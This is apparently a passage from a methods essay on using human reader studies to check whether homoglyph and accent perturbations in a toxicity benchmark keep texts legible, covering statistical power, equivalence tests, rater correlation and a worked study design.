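The calculation also assumes that readers make their mistakes independently. Suppose 80% of the texts are clear to everyone and the other 20% contain a word that everyone misreads, such as "man" altered to look like "ban". Each reader is again right 80% of the time, but so is the majority, no matter how many readers are added. Researchers can distinguish these cases by looking at individual votes, because independent mistakes produce many four-to-one and three-to-two splits, while shared mistakes produce unanimous wrong answers.

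### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

In a small study, the lack of a statistically significant difference between readers' accuracy on clean and altered text does not show that the alteration is harmless, though studies often draw that conclusion. Suppose readers give the original label to 48 of 50 clean texts and 44 of 50 altered ones. The difference of 8 percentage points is not significant by the usual standard. The 90% confidence interval for the loss in accuracy runs from about −1 to 17 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no harm to an alteration that changes the label of about one text in six.

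A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A test with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 people would detect it only about 30% of the time.

Card and colleagues also examined human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. They found 117 comparisons in 41 papers, all using rating scales. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. About a third did not report the number of ratings per item. Using rating data from several larger projects, they simulated the most common design, three workers and 100 items. With the variation typical of most of those projects, this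 design had too little power to reliably detect differences between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommended using more workers per item and more items.

In those studies, researchers mostly hoped to find a difference, so low power worked against them. A benchmark builder who hopes to find no difference has the opposite incentive, because a smaller, noisier study is more likely to produce that result.

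#### How many judgements would be enough?

An equivalence test avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the claim that the alteration is harmless. The builder first chooses the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, $\delta$, and then tests whether the data rule out a drop that large. Only a drop matters here, so the test can be one-sided. If readers' accuracy is $p$ on both versions, the number of independent judgements needed for each version is

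$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the alteration harmless, and 0.842 to 80% power. At 95% accuracy, ruling out a 5-point drop takes about 235 judgements per version, and ruling out a 2-point drop takes about 1,470. These figures assume that the true drop is zero. If the alteration lowers accuracy by 1 point, ruling out a 5-point drop takes about 400 judgements per version.

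By this standard, *TextBugger* provides fairly good evidence. Human accuracy was only 0.6 points lower on its 500 altered texts than on its 500 clean ones. If each text counts as one observation, the one-sided 95% limit on the drop is about 2.8 points. The study therefore rules out a 5-point drop but not a 2-point one.

Five people who read the same text tend to agree, so their answers are not independent and contain less information than answers about five different texts. If each text has $m$ readers and the correlation between their answers is $\rho$, a study needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgements. With five readers and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so 235 independent judgements become 517, or about 104 texts in each version. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition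 for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 participants and 40 stimuli. That number doesn't transfer directly to labels, which are a different kind of data. But the survey of accented sentences collected more than 1,600 judgements and still had only 12 stimuli.

### Mistakes that a larger study repeats

A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct a flaw that affects every judgement. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's texts are invalid, but the readers know the originals and accept all the altered versions. After 1,000 texts, the calculated upper limit on the share of invalid texts is 0.3%, so the larger study only makes the benchmark's builder more confident in a wrong answer.

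Several common choices can make text seem more legible than it is:

- **Readers know the original.** This is unavoidable when researchers check their own alterations. Seth and colleagues ranked pairs of altered words themselves while working out how to generate their substitutions. That is reasonable during development, but it could not replace the judgements of outside workers they collected later.
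- **Screening removes people who struggle.** Many of the workers whom Seth and colleagues screened out were apparently spammers, but a check that rejects people for misreading altered words also removes mistakes that the study is supposed to count. A test on unaltered text would catch spammers without doing this.
- **Everyone sees one font.** A builder will naturally choose a font in which the characters display well. SinoGlyphBench used Noto Sans for the images it gave to models and tried only Noto Serif as an alternative. A reading study limited to one font would likewise leave other fonts untested.
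- **Readers have as long as they like.** Boucher and colleagues' respondents took just under three minutes on average for 17 sentences, about ten seconds each including the typing. People scrolling through messages may give each one much less time.

Comparing perturbed text with clean text can partly cancel these biases, since patient readers do well on both versions. But patience helps more with difficult text, so the comparison will still underestimate the harm from the perturbations.

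### What a small study can settle

Small studies are still very good at exposing gross illegibility. If 30% of a benchmark's texts were invalid, the chance that 12 randomly chosen texts would all be valid is only 1.4%. A team could catch such a benchmark before publishing it by having a few colleagues who have never seen the originals spend an afternoon reading a sample.

A small study can also support a claim that something happens, as opposed to a claim about how often it happens. The classifier's six confirmed errors on accented sentences establish that such failures exist, however it would have performed on other sentences.

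For near-identical glyphs, a small study may be enough to support a broader claim because it is not the only evidence. Software can first identify the texts that render identically to the originals, and these need no human readers. When a few pixels differ, the builder can draw on what is known about how people read. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that this prior information is especially valuable when a study has observed no events, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If earlier tests of the same glyphs count as 200 texts with no invalid ones, then 50 new valid texts lower the upper limit on the invalid rate to 1.2%, compared with 5.8% for the new texts alone.

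The builder has to justify the number 200, though. Good results for a Cyrillic а in one font are relevant to the same letter in a similar font, but not to a homoglyph of 6 that might be read as an 8, or to a heavily accented sentence. For those, nearly all the evidence has to come from the new study.

### A worked design for a 1,000-item benchmark

A hypothetical toxicity benchmark contains 1,000 altered texts. It covers five families of visible change: near-identical homoglyphs, looser look-alikes, added accents, fullwidth and mathematical letters, and digits or symbols in place of letters. Each family has a light version, with 10% of the letters altered, and a heavy version, with 40%. This gives ten groups of 100 texts, and half the texts in each group were toxic before they were altered.

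The builder first runs the model on all 1,000 texts, then draws 30 at random from each group, 15 toxic and 15 harmless, for a total of 300. The builder then adds every failure that the random sample missed. If the model fails on 118 texts, about 35 of those will already be in the sample and about 83 will not, so people check about 383 texts. The extra texts must not count towards estimates for the whole benchmark, because the builder did not choose them at random.

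Five people see the altered version of each text and five others see the clean version. That takes 3,830 judgements, or 128 people with about 30 texts each. Nobody sees both versions of a text, so no one can use a remembered original to decode the altered one. Everyone sees a mixture of clean and altered texts, so a strict reader affects both arms of the study and does not make one look more toxic. The builder screens readers on unaltered text only and recruits people who resemble the benchmark's intended audience.

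Readers first label the text, using the same question and definitions that produced the original labels, plus an option for "I cannot read this". They then type out what the text says. Labelling comes first because typing could help them decode a word they would otherwise have missed. Readers do both steps for the clean and perturbed versions, so the builder can use the clean version to measure ordinary labelling disagreements and copying mistakes. When scoring how accurately readers recovered the text, the builder scores the words that decide the label separately from the rest.

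Each reader sees the text on a phone or a computer, in one of several fonts assigned at random, and the builder records the font and device. The builder uses a pilot to set a time limit for the labelling step that nearly everyone can meet on clean text. The text then reappears for the typing step, which has no time limit.

Boucher and colleagues paid $1.50 for about three minutes. At that rate, a 15-minute session would cost $7.50 per reader, or $960 in total before the platform's fees.

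With five readers per text and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the random sample would have roughly this precision:

| Result reported for | Texts in the random sample | Upper limit if none is invalid | Smallest drop in accuracy the study could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 300 | 1.0% | 2.9 points |
| One family | 60 | 4.9% | 6.6 points |
| One family at one strength | 30 | 9.5% | 9.3 points |

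The last column assumes 95% accuracy on clean text, no true drop and 80% power. We can learn a good deal about the benchmark as a whole from this study, but it can detect only large problems in a single group. A builder who needs to certify heavy accents separately would need more texts from that group.

The builder should write down the acceptable drop and the planned analysis before collecting data. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which means running the planned test on many artificial datasets with an assumed effect and counting how often it succeeds. The analysis should allow the effect of the alteration to differ between texts and between readers. Barr and colleagues found that leaving out such differences can produce far too many false positives. In an equivalence test, leaving them out could make a harmful alteration look safe.

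The published results should include an interval for every estimate, the number of people excluded and why, and each vote with an anonymous reader number. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) explains that public benchmarks often omit these identifiers, which its method needs to measure variation between raters. It also found that accounting for this variation makes results less significant, so studies need larger budgets than simpler methods suggest.

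Finally, the builder can correct the model's failure rate. Suppose the majority of readers reject the original label for 6 of the 300 random texts and for 20 of the 118 failures. (Texts with a three-to-two split should go to five more readers first.) The 6 texts suggest an invalid share of about 2%, with an upper limit of 3.9%. If that sample were the only evidence, the model's failure rate on valid texts could be anywhere from 8.2% to 12.3%. But readers have checked all the failures, so the builder knows that 98 of them are valid. The invalid share is at least 2%, because readers have found 20 invalid texts, and probably no more than 3.9%. The failure rate on valid texts is therefore between

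$$\frac{9.8\%}{1 - 0.02} = 10.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9.8\%}{1 - 0.039} = 10.2\%$$

This range does not include the chance that a panel chose the wrong majority label, which the builder can estimate from the individual votes.
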